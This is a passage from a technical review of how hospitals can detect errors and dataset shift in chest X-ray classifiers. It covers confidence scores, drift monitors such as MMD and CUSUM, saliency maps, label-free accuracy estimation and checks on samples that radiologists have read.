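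None of the scores consistently beat the softmax probability. They were informative, since error-detection AUROCs could reach above 0.75 on every dataset. But with thresholds that sent a fifth of the correct answers for review, they still missed a large share of the errors on most datasets. On the chest films, an ensemble raised the classification AUROC from 0.871 to 0.877. Such an improvement lowers the AURC even if the ensemble's confidence is no better at ranking errors.

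One of the nine scores, TrustScore, uses distances between features. It divides the distance to the nearest training image of any other class by the distance to the nearest one of the predicted class. TrustScore did well on some datasets but much worse than softmax on the chest films, where the features of films with and without pneumonia overlapped. Bernhardt and colleagues conclude that a score that detects unfamiliar images or produces well-calibrated probabilities won't necessarily find errors on familiar images.

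*FailCatcher* (Steinmetz and colleagues, 2026) presents a broader benchmark that includes shifted images. It covers ten scores, including softmax, ensembles, dropout and nearest-neighbour distance. Chapagai and colleagues cite its results as further evidence that no score consistently beats simple baselines. The benchmark includes test images from other sources for abdominal CT, tissue slides and skin photographs, but not for PneumoniaMNIST, its only chest X-ray dataset, so it offers no direct evidence about chest X-rays from a new hospital.

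### A hospital held out of training

In *Understanding Silent Failures in Medical Image Classification*, Bungert, Kobelke and Jaeger (2023) tested chest X-ray classifiers on images from new hospitals. They pooled the Stanford, NIH and Boston collections and kept only the findings that all three label. They held out either the NIH or the Stanford images to represent a new hospital and trained a DenseNet-121 on the rest. In a separate test, they degraded images from hospitals used in training by changing the brightness, blurring, warping or adding noise.

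The table gives their AURCs for chest X-rays in percent, where lower is better. Each figure is the average of three training runs, and the last column is also averaged over the two held-out hospitals.

| Score | Familiar hospitals | Damaged films | New hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 15.3 | 18.6 | 23.1 |
| Entropy of the softmax | 15.5 | 18.9 | 23.6 |
| Softmax averaged over dropout runs | 14.9 | 17.9 | 22.1 |
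| Entropy of the average over dropout runs | 15.1 | 18.2 | 22.7 |
| Average entropy over dropout runs | 15.1 | 18.2 | 22.7 |
| ConfidNet | 15.1 | 18.5 | 22.8 |
| DeepGamblers, softmax averaged over dropout runs | 14.4 | 19.0 | 24.4 |
| DeepGamblers, its own score | 19.4 | 26.5 | 32.8 |
| DeVries and Taylor's learned confidence | 14.7 | 18.4 | 23.5 |

ConfidNet is an extra network trained to predict the probability the classifier gives to the true class. DeepGamblers changes the classifier's training so that it can assign some probability to abstaining, and uses that probability as the score. Both need additional training, but at a new hospital neither did better than the softmax averaged over dropout runs.

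Moving to another hospital affected the AURC far more than the choice of score did. The move raised the AURC for plain softmax by 7.8 points, and the best alternative score reduced that increase by only one point. The move also did more harm than damage to the films, such as blur and noise, did on average, although such damage is easier to see than a difference between hospitals.

Dropout's small advantage may not be dependable either. It made the results worse for every score and at every intensity when Bungert and colleagues darkened the chest films, but improved the results when they brightened the films. The best score could therefore vary between two new hospitals whose films differ from the training data only in exposure.

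It is harder to tell whether confidence became less informative at the new hospital. If the classifier made 50% more errors at every level of coverage, the AURC would rise by 50%, almost exactly the increase for softmax, even though the errors would be spread over the confidence ranking just as before. The result could therefore come from more errors alone, or from more errors combined with a worse ranking.

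When NIH was the new hospital, its different labelling rules could also have added errors that no score based only on the image could reliably predict.

Bungert and colleagues conclude that none of the scores prevents silent failures reliably enough for clinical use. To look for causes, they built a tool that maps the classifier's features in three dimensions and displays the wrong answers with the highest confidence. It showed that chest X-rays from the new hospital were blurrier, but they couldn't connect the blur to particular diseases without a clinical expert. The causes were easier to find in skin photographs, where some malignant lesions from the new source were small, bright and round, like the benign ones in the training data.

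### When the most confident answers are wrong

A hospital can send the films with the lowest confidence scores to a radiologist and accept the classifier's answers on the rest. Those answers should become more accurate as it sends more films away. Srivastava, Patel and colleagues tested this in *Rescuing referral failures during automated diagnosis of domain-shifted medical images* (2023) by training classifiers to recognise five conditions on Stanford films and using them on NIH films. With most of their methods, accuracy on the remaining films did not rise steadily, and the problem was clear for three of the five conditions.

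An analysis of retinal photographs suggests why confidence scores can miss a classifier's errors. The classifier gave strongly positive outputs to some healthy eyes photographed in another country, so it was more confident in these false positives than in many of its correct negatives. A confidence threshold can then remove those correct negatives and keep the false positives.

For example, a classifier might read 100 films and give 20 positive reports, 14 of them false, and 80 negative reports, 8 of them wrong. Its error rate is 22%. If every positive report is more confident than every negative one, and errors are spread evenly within each group, sending away the 50 least confident films removes only negative reports. The remaining 50 films include all 14 false positives and 3 missed findings, so the error rate rises to 34%.

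A simple remedy is to rank the positive and negative answers separately and refer the same share of each. In the example, this leaves 7 false reports and 4 missed findings among 50 films, so the error rate stays at 22%. The rate would fall if wrong answers tended to have lower confidence than right ones within each group. Srivastava and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, across all referral rates. On the NIH films, separate rankings raised it from 0.754 to 0.844 without changing the classifier. Dropout lowered it to 0.735, although it helped slightly in the test by Bungert and colleagues.

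Training the network to ignore differences between the two hospitals worked equally well, with a balanced accuracy of 0.846. This method needs films from the new hospital, though not their diagnoses, so it can't be used until the first images arrive.

The difference in disease frequency may explain much of the problem. Between 46% and 59% of the training films were positive for each condition, compared with 2% to 12% of the NIH films. A classifier trained on films of which about half show disease is likely to report disease too often where it is rare. The two collections were also labelled by different methods, which Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge as a further difficulty.

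### Confidence at Stanford and in Hanoi

Chapagai and colleagues partly avoided the labelling problem by using films with consensus labels from radiologists at both new hospitals. They trained a vision transformer, which processes an image as a grid of patches, alongside the DenseNet-121, and tested both models on 21,834 films from NIH, 720 from Stanford and 3,000 from Hanoi.

Both networks still ranked films well. On the eight findings shared with Stanford, the transformer's classification AUROC fell from 0.844 to 0.803, a slightly larger drop than the DenseNet's. On the ten findings testable in Hanoi, the transformer's AUROC rose from 0.817 to 0.886 and the DenseNet's from 0.829 to 0.893.

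The operating thresholds transferred much less well. DenseNet's sensitivity for edema fell from 0.424 at NIH to 0.008 at Stanford, where it caught one of 121 cases and the transformer caught none. DenseNet's sensitivity for cardiomegaly fell from 0.409 to 0.136. Some sensitivities rose. The transformer's went from 0.495 to 0.700 for atelectasis at Stanford and from 0.202 to 0.447 for fibrosis in Hanoi.

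The confidence score was the distance between the finding's logit and the logit of its operating threshold. For positive reports, its error-detection AUROC with the DenseNet was 0.646 at NIH, 0.607 at Stanford and 0.685 in Hanoi. The score therefore ranked errors about as well after the move as before it, even though the number and kind of errors had changed. This makes it more plausible that the higher AURCs in the test by Bungert and colleagues came mainly from extra errors.

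A second score, a simple form of test-time augmentation, compared the classifier's probability for each film with its probability for the film's mirror image. It did slightly better than the distance from the threshold with the DenseNet at Stanford (0.616 against 0.607). In the other five combinations of network and hospital, the distance from the threshold was the best single score.

Keeping only the more confident half of the positive reports lowered the share of false ones by 6 to 14 percentage points, depending on the network and hospital. For the DenseNet in Hanoi, it fell from 57% to 42%. Of the 580 reports set aside there, about 412 were false, so a radiologist who checked them would mostly be correcting mistakes. But about 244 false reports would remain in the unchecked half.

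An AUROC of 0.65 is also too low for a strict safety check. If confidence is normally distributed with equal spread for correct and wrong reports, a threshold that sends 20% of the correct reports for review catches only 38% of the wrong ones.

Confidence did better at finding missed diseases, with AUROCs of 0.70 to 0.84 across the networks and hospitals. In many misses, the probability is just below the threshold. Edema at Stanford was probably an exception. If the logits of films with edema are normally distributed, a sensitivity of 0.424 puts their average 0.2 standard deviations below the threshold, and a sensitivity of 0.008 puts it 2.4 below. Most of the missed cases would then be far enough below the threshold to look like confident negatives.

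### Do saliency maps help?

A saliency map is a heatmap of the parts of an image that contributed most to the classifier's output. Hospitals might show one beside each positive report, hoping that a radiologist will notice if the classifier has responded to the wrong part of the image. Chapagai and colleagues tested whether such maps could be used to detect errors automatically.

Grad-CAM produced the maps for the DenseNet. The network's last layers divide an image into a 10 × 10 grid with 1,024 features in each square. Grad-CAM multiplies the features in each square by the weights for the finding, adds them up and then drops any negative totals. Before that last step, the average over the grid equals the finding's logit minus a constant. The map therefore spreads the same evidence as the logit over the image, and the only information it can add is where that evidence lies.

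To measure this, the researchers divided the share of the map's signal inside the chest by the share of the image the chest covered. If 90% of the signal is inside the chest and the chest covers 60% of the image, the result is 1.5. A value of 1 means the signal is no more concentrated on the chest than on the rest of the image.

The DenseNet's median values were between 1.55 and 1.67 at all three hospitals for both correct and false reports. False reports mostly came from strong evidence inside the chest, so their maps looked as plausible as those of correct reports. The maps were also imprecise. On Stanford films, the brightest point lay inside the radiologists' outline of the finding 57.5% of the time for the DenseNet and 38.1% for the transformer, compared with 88.8% for the points other radiologists marked as most representative.

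The main test combined the distance from the threshold with the mirror-image comparison, first without the saliency measure and then with it. The researchers fitted both versions on NIH patients and applied them unchanged to the other hospitals. The table gives the AUROCs for detecting errors for positive reports, and how much they changed when saliency was added.

| Hospital | Distance from threshold, DenseNet | Saliency alone, DenseNet | Change from adding saliency, DenseNet | Change from adding saliency, transformer |
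|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.646 | 0.484 | +0.002 | 0.000 |
| Stanford | 0.607 | 0.487 | −0.009 | +0.005 |
| Hanoi | 0.685 | 0.618 | −0.023 | +0.002 |

The 95% confidence intervals rule out a gain above 0.011 from adding saliency for either network at any of the hospitals. Adding it made error detection significantly worse for the DenseNet in Hanoi. At NIH, reports with more concentrated maps were slightly more likely to be false after accounting for the other two scores, so the combined detector learned to rate them as slightly more likely to be false. In Hanoi, reports with more concentrated maps were more often correct.

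Much of this reversal probably comes from the mix of findings, because the saliency measure was close to chance within individual findings at both hospitals. With the DenseNet, LIME and SHAP maps also did better in Hanoi than at NIH, so Grad-CAM alone doesn't explain the reversal.

Refitting the detector with labelled films from each hospital did not significantly improve its detection of false reports. It did improve detection of missed diseases at Stanford, raising the AUROC by 0.030 for the DenseNet and 0.052 for the transformer. Chapagai and colleagues still argue that a hospital with its own labelled films would do better to use them to reset the operating thresholds and confidence scores.

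## Does an alarm come before accuracy falls?

Published evidence doesn't show that an alarm comes before accuracy falls. The most informative test on real films is *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues, 2024), which ran several monitors on data spanning the arrival of COVID-19. One monitor raised an alarm, but the classifier's AUROC hardly changed, so the study couldn't show whether an alarm precedes a fall. Studies that alter films artificially do reduce accuracy, but they can only test whether alarms and accuracy losses occur together, not which comes first.

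### Four possible outcomes

A monitor either raises an alarm or doesn't, and the classifier either gets worse or doesn't.

| | Classifier gets worse | Classifier does as well as before, or better |
|---|---|---|
| **Alarm** | Useful warning, if it comes in time | Alarm about a harmless change |
| **No alarm** | Missed failure | Normal operation |

An alarm can be correct that the images have changed even if the change doesn't harm the classifier. In a test by Stammel and colleagues, classifiers did better on an unfamiliar make of scanner, so an alarm about the new images would have been correct even though accuracy hadn't fallen. The false-alarm rate excludes such alarms because it counts only those raised when nothing has changed. If a hospital goes through 20 detectable changes in five years and three of them harm the classifier, a perfect shift detector will raise 17 alarms about harmless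 changes.

If a new scanner causes the errors, the images and the accuracy both change with its first film, so no detector can warn of the loss in advance. It can only raise an alarm before confirmed diagnoses reveal the loss, which could still be valuable because diagnoses accumulate slowly. Suppose sensitivity for effusion falls from 80% to 70% in a department that confirms 30 effusions a month. The monthly figure has a standard error of about 8 percentage points, so the fall could easily be mistaken for chance variation for several months. An alarm can come before the loss itself only if the shift builds up gradually, for example when a hospital replaces its scanners one room at a time.

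To show that a detector gives early warning, a study would have to run it on films in date order, with the alarm threshold fixed beforehand, and collect diagnoses for the same films later. It could then compare the date of the alarm with the date accuracy began to fall. It would need several such falls, and long periods of stable accuracy in which to count unnecessary alarms.

### Adding up weak flags

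A detector that is too weak to judge single films may still work well on a whole day's films. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, a department that takes 300 films a day gets 15 flags on average. If the films are independent, the standard deviation is √(300 × 0.05 × 0.95), or about 3.8. If all the films now come from a new scanner and the detector flags 10% of them, the department gets 30 flags, about four standard deviations more than usual. When flags are added up over several days, the excess grows in proportion to the number of days, but the standard deviation grows only with the square root of that number, so smaller changes can eventually be detected too.

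| Situation | Flags a day | Excess after one day, in standard deviations | Excess after seven days |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| All films from the new scanner, 10% flagged | 30 | 4.0 | 10.5 |
| A third of films from the new scanner, 10% of those flagged | 20 | 1.3 | 3.5 |
| All films flagged at 7% | 21 | 1.6 | 4.2 |

The last row uses the flag rate of the idealised Mahalanobis detector with 1,024 features, which was nearly useless for single films.

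Zamzmi and colleagues add up small daily differences with a cumulative sum, or CUSUM. For an upward change, the running total after day i is

S_i = max(0, S_{i−1} + x_i − μ − k)

Here x_i is the day's value, μ is its usual average, and k is an allowance, often half a standard deviation, that keeps ordinary variation from building up in S. The alarm goes off when S exceeds a limit, commonly four standard deviations. If x_i is the daily number of flags and a third of the films come from the new scanner, S rises by about 3 flags a day and passes the limit of 15 after five or six days on average. If the daily counts were normally distributed, this rule would raise a false alarm about once a year.

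Real counts probably vary more than this, because some patients have several films and the share of bedside films changes from day to day. A hospital should measure its own day-to-day variation instead of using the formula. Zamzmi and colleagues applied the method to each day's average similarity score. In a simulation it detected a change from adult to children's films within a day, but they monitored only the images, so we can't tell whether a classifier would have got worse.

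Comparing whole batches can also reveal changes that no single film would show. If a hospital begins to see fewer women, each woman's film still looks as familiar as before. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a common batch test, measures how far apart two groups of films lie in feature space. It then shuffles the films between the groups many times and recalculates the distance to judge whether the original was unusual. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, by Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, reports using this test to detect changes in the share of women among chest X-ray patients. With features from networks trained without diagnoses, the test detected 85% of the changes on average from batches of 250 films, and all of them from batches of 1,000. The false alarm rate stayed at around 5%. A hospital that takes 300 films a day would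 need just over three days to collect 1,000.

Pooling makes the alarm more reliable as evidence of a change, but not as evidence of harm.

### Chest X-rays through the first wave of COVID-19

Kore and colleagues compared four ways of monitoring a chest X-ray classifier, using 239,235 frontal films taken between 2016 and 2020 at a three-site hospital system in Mississauga, Ontario. The classifier was a DenseNet-121 trained on the Boston collection and then on 10,000 local films from the first half of 2016.

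| Monitor | What it follows | Result when COVID-19 arrived |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | AUROC averaged over the findings, with labels from the radiology reports | Roughly stable |
| Images | 512 features from an autoencoder | Not plotted separately |
| Outputs | The classifier's 14 probabilities | Not plotted separately |
| Images and outputs combined | Both sets of numbers | Alarm, after a delay |

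At each step, the combined monitor used the MMD test to compare 500 films from one 30-day period with 500 from an earlier one, with a 30-day gap between them. It detected the arrival of COVID-19 and the end of the first wave. Kore and colleagues don't report the detection delay in days. Some delay is to be expected, since the first COVID-19 films made up only a small part of a month's images. The pandemic also kept other patients away, and the researchers had to lengthen some periods to reach 500 films.

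The alarm at the end of the wave makes sense because the earlier period moves forward too. By then it contained many COVID-19 films, so a return to the usual mix was a change. This design could miss a shift spread over a year, because each month would look much like the one two months before. Comparing every month with a fixed reference set would avoid this, but seasonal illnesses might then raise an alarm every winter.

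Judged by average AUROC, this was probably an alarm about a harmless change, but a stable average can hide losses. When Kore and colleagues changed the mix of patients from two of the hospital sites, the average scores moved by less than 3%, while scores for single findings were more sensitive. AUROC also does not take the operating threshold into account. The labels were extracted from reports by the Stanford program, and the researchers warn that a shift can make automatic labels less accurate. None of the 14 labels was COVID-19, so a classifier that reported the cloudy areas in the lungs as an opacity could be right without recognising the new disease.

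The monitors' sensitivity varied widely when Kore and colleagues deliberately changed the mix of patients, using 4,000 films before and after the change. The combined monitor raised an alarm when they replaced 5% of the films with films of patients aged 18 to 35, but for patients over 65 they had to replace 30%. They couldn't explain the difference. The monitor didn't detect even the largest increase in the share of men with batches of 500 films, but with 4,000 it detected an increase once they had replaced 40%. A hospital that takes 300 films a day needs about two weeks to collect 4,000, and a small hospital needs much longer.

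Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues needed far fewer films than the Mississauga study to detect a change in the share of women. If about half of the Mississauga patients were men, the largest changes in the two studies were similar in size, so the features are a likely reason for the difference in films needed. Features from an autoencoder must describe everything needed to redraw the film, and most of that is unrelated to the patient's sex.

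*Scalable Drift Monitoring in Medical Imaging AI* (2024) describes another monitor, run on 18 months of chest X-rays from Massachusetts that included the start of the pandemic. It also detected the shift, but the effect on AUROC differed between findings. For one finding, AUROC had varied widely in the reference period, so it is unclear whether the pandemic caused its later changes.

*CheXstray* comes closer to the design needed to answer this question. Soin, Merkow and colleagues ran a classifier on dated films from Alicante and compared a drift score, which needed no diagnoses, with the AUROC calculated from labels over the same period. The score combined file metadata, image features and the classifier's probabilities. It agreed well with the AUROC overall, but the researchers had simulated the drift, and agreement over time doesn't establish that the score moved first. Accuracy over time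 was also hard to measure, partly because the films from the test year, 2014, included only 17 with edema. Physicians began to take over the labelling from a computer program that year, so the measured AUROC could change without any change in the classifier.

### Thirty changes to the same films

When researchers alter the films themselves, they know exactly what has changed and can measure how much worse a classifier does on the same patients. In *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) tested two public DenseNet-121 classifiers, one trained on Stanford films and the other on Boston films, on small versions of NIH films for five findings. They altered the films at three strengths in each of ten ways: brightness, contrast, gamma, noise, blur, rotation, lower resolution, a blocked-out centre, darkened edges and a mixture. Rotation, for example, ranged from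 3 to 12 degrees.

One monitor followed the features, reduced from 1,024 to the 64 combinations that capture the most variation, and the other followed the five logits. Each used a version of the MMD test to compare 200 unaltered reference films with 200 altered ones, and raised an alarm if fewer than 5% of the random shuffles gave a distance at least as large as the observed one.

The feature monitor raised an alarm in 97% of the 60 cases (two classifiers, 30 changes each), and the logit monitor in 52%. On unaltered films, each monitor raised one or two alarms in 30 tests, so a high false-alarm rate can't explain the difference. The feature monitor detected 90% of the mildest changes.

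Detecting more changes helps only if the changes matter. In 22 of the 60 cases, the alteration improved the classifier's calibration. Badea and colleagues therefore looked for a change that a monitor could detect but that could not affect the diagnosis.

### Moving the features without moving the diagnosis

The classifier's last layer turns the features h into logits z by

z = Wh + b

W is a table of weights with one row per finding, and b is a list of constants. If something shifts the features by δ, the new logits are

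W(h + δ) + b = Wh + b + Wδ

The logits stay the same whenever Wδ = 0, where W is the classifier's final weight matrix and δ is the change in a film's features. Suppose a classifier has two features and one logit, h₁ + 2h₂. Raising h₁ by 2 and lowering h₂ by 1 changes the logit by 2 − 2 = 0, even though the features have changed a lot. With 1,024 features and five independent rows of weights, there are 1,019 independent directions in which the features can change without affecting any logit.

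To construct such a shift, Badea and colleagues started from the direction v in which the reference films vary most and removed the part that the last layer uses:

δ = v − Wᵀ(WWᵀ)⁻¹Wv

Multiplying by W confirms that it works, because Wδ = Wv − WWᵀ(WWᵀ)⁻¹Wv = Wv − Wv = 0.

They also tested a stricter version, which leaves all 18 of the classifiers' outputs unchanged, on both classifiers at three strengths. (Some of the 18 rows are practically zero, so the calculation uses a generalised inverse.) The feature monitor raised an alarm all six times and the logit monitor never did. No output changed by more than 4 × 10⁻¹⁴, which is rounding error. The feature alarms were correct, since the features had shifted, but every diagnosis stayed the same.

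Ordinary changes to the image are less extreme, but for the typical alteration, about 87% of the squared change in the features still lay in directions that the five logits ignore. The remaining 13% is far more than the 0.5% expected from a change in a random direction, so the alterations did affect what the classifier uses.

The feature monitor can also fail to raise an alarm when predictions get worse. Badea and colleagues trained new last layers for two other networks and then shifted the features just enough to raise all five logits by the same amount. The logit monitor raised an alarm for the two larger shifts in each network, and the Brier score got worse. The feature monitor raised no alarm for any shift. A small movement in a direction that the last layer weights heavily can change the probabilities but be hard to detect in the features.

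### Which signal predicted the damage?

To compare how well the signals predict loss of performance, Badea and colleagues fitted a line relating each signal to that loss. They fitted it on nine of the ten kinds of alteration with one classifier, then predicted the loss for the remaining kind with the other classifier. The table gives the average error of these predictions, divided by the error from always predicting the average loss seen in the nine. A value below 1 means the signal predicted the loss better than that average did.

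| Signal | Brier score | AUROC | F1 at a fixed threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift in the average probabilities | 0.46 | 1.63 | 1.74 |
| Shift in the average logits | 0.71 | 0.93 | 1.09 |
| MMD on the probabilities | 0.85 | 0.59 | 0.75 |
| Shift in the average features | 1.04 | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| MMD on the features | 1.11 | 0.57 | 0.61 |

The shift in the average probabilities was the best predictor of a worse Brier score, and the feature signals did not help predict it. For AUROC and F1, the order was nearly reversed. This is partly because the Brier score is calculated from the probabilities, so a large shift in them tends to change it. An equal rise in every logit, however, changes the probabilities without changing the AUROC. A hospital therefore has to decide which kind of performance loss it wants to detect before it can choose a monitor. Only the Brier comparison was part of the original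 plan, and the researchers treat the AUROC and F1 comparisons as exploratory.

These rankings may not carry over to a hospital, because the alterations are artificial and none of them reproduces a particular scanner or a different group of patients. The two classifiers had average AUROCs of 0.733 and 0.714 on the NIH films, below the preset minimum of 0.75, and the researchers decided to keep them only after seeing these scores. The two other networks passed their own test, with AUROCs of 0.765 and 0.772. With them, feature monitoring again detected every shift that the last layer ignores and logit monitoring detected none, so that result, which also follows from the algebra, doesn't depend on weak classifiers. The ranking of the signals is less secure, because the feature signals did help to predict the Brier score with these networks. The experiment also introduces each alteration all at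 once, so it can't measure whether an alarm comes before accuracy falls.

### Estimating accuracy without diagnoses

Another approach is to estimate the classifier's accuracy from its confidence. In a perfectly calibrated classifier, answers given with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time, so its average confidence equals its accuracy. Real classifiers are often overconfident, and most methods correct for this using labelled films from the training hospital. One of them, average thresholded confidence, sets a threshold so that the share of answers above it at the training hospital equals the accuracy there. If 90% of those answers are correct and 90% have a confidence above 0.8, the threshold is 0.8. If 84% of answers at the new hospital exceed 0.8, the method estimates that accuracy there is 84%.

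*Label-free estimation of clinically relevant performance metrics under distribution shifts* (Flühmann, Bissoto and colleagues, 2025) extended this to sensitivity and other measures by treating positive and negative answers separately. Suppose a classifier reports an effusion on 200 of 1,000 films, and the method estimates that 70% of the 200 positive answers and 95% of the 800 negative ones are correct. The classifier would then have caught an estimated 140 effusions and missed 40, for an estimated sensitivity of 140/180, or 78%.

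One study trained classifiers for pleural effusion, cardiomegaly and pneumothorax on films from Stanford, Alicante and NIH, and tested each on films from all three. Estimates of accuracy were off by an average of 0.007 at the training hospital and 0.05 at the others. An error of 0.05 is about as large as many of the drops a hospital would want to detect, so an estimate might not show a fall from 0.90 to 0.85. The version of average threshold confidence that treats positive and negative answers separately did best overall.

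Flühmann and colleagues also tested what happens when a classifier relies on a misleading cue. They added white bars to the sides of Stanford films so that, in training, the bars matched the presence or absence of an effusion 80% of the time. When the bars matched less often in the test films, the classifier got worse. The estimates fell too, but not far enough, so the methods overestimated its performance when the cue failed most often. *Distance Matters For Improving Performance Estimation Under Covariate Shift* (Roschewitz and Glocker, 2023) gives a more general reason for such overestimates, which is that softmax confidence poorly captures the errors a classifier makes because it has never seen that kind of image.

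All the methods struggled when Flühmann and colleagues changed how common effusion was, from 38% of films to anything between 5% and 95%. Consider a classifier that catches 80% of effusions and correctly clears 90% of other films. Among 1,000 films, it would give these results:

| Films with effusion | Effusions caught | False reports | Positive reports that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 380 | 304 | 62 | 83% |
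| 50 | 40 | 95 | 30% |

Each kind of film still looks the same, so the classifier's confidence in its positive reports may change only a little while the share of those reports that are correct falls sharply. Changes of this size do occur between the public collections. The methods that treat positive and negative answers separately estimated the change in that share better than the others, but still with large errors. They also estimated a change in sensitivity when there was none.

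In *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026) present MOVAL, a more elaborate tool that corrects the confidence separately for each category and averages the estimates from several confidence scores. They tested it on everyday photographs, skin photographs and MRI scans, but not on chest X-rays. On skin photographs from seven other institutions, its accuracy estimates were off by an average of 3.9 percentage points. But across the three classification tasks, its estimates were off by about 16 points for sensitivity and 24 for the share of positive reports that are correct. They also chose a different combination of scores for each task, which may make the results look better than a hospital could expect.

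Li and colleagues designed MOVAL mainly for acquisition shifts. They advise that the labelling rules and patient population should stay the same and disease should be about as common as before. A move to another hospital usually breaks at least one of these conditions. They recommend checking a small labelled sample when estimated performance falls below the hospital's acceptable level, when the confidence scores disagree, or when disease seems to have become much more or less common.

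Simulating the new films, as Stammel and colleagues did for scanners, has a similar limit. In their tests, changes in patients had smaller, more variable and less predictable effects than changes of scanner.

### What a hospital can do

An alarm is a reason to look for a cause, and the first checks are usually easy. Badea and colleagues suggest reviewing scanner settings, image processing and file routing when the alarm comes from the features alone. They would withdraw or recalibrate the classifier only with further evidence, such as a change in its outputs or confirmed diagnoses.

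The most direct evidence is a sample of local films that radiologists have read. Suppose the classifier has processed 2,000 films and reported effusions on 200 of them. Radiologists check 100 of the positive films and find that 70 are correct. They also check 300 of the negative films, chosen at random, and find 6 missed effusions. Scaled up to all 2,000 films, that is 140 effusions caught and 36 missed, a sensitivity of about 80%. Flühmann and colleagues use the same arithmetic, but with the classifier's confidence in place of radiologists' diagnoses.

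Most of the uncertainty comes from having only six missed cases, so the true sensitivity could be anywhere from about 64% to 91%. Reading more films near the operating threshold would find missed cases faster, because many of them score just below it. But some of the sample should still be random, to catch misses that score far below it, as most of the missed edema at Stanford probably did.

A hospital can use the same labelled films to reset the thresholds. To catch about 90% of effusions, a hospital with 50 confirmed cases would set the threshold just below the 45th highest probability among them. It should then count the false reports at that threshold and confirm the result on films it didn't use to choose the threshold. With 50 cases, the sensitivity on new films could still be from about 79% to 96%. If the ranking has become worse, the hospital needs to retrain the classifier or stop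 using it for that finding.

Hospitals should run these checks regularly, not only after an alarm, because what counts as a disease can change without altering the images. Kore and colleagues point out that the sample also has to match the current mix of patients. Suppose a classifier is right on 92% of outpatient films and 80% of inpatient films, and the hospital always checks 90 outpatient films and 10 inpatient ones. The measured accuracy is about 91%. If the mix of patients reverses and the sample doesn't, the check will still give 91%, although the true accuracy has fallen to about 81%. A shift detector can help here, even if it can't measure harm, by prompting the hospital to draw a new sample.
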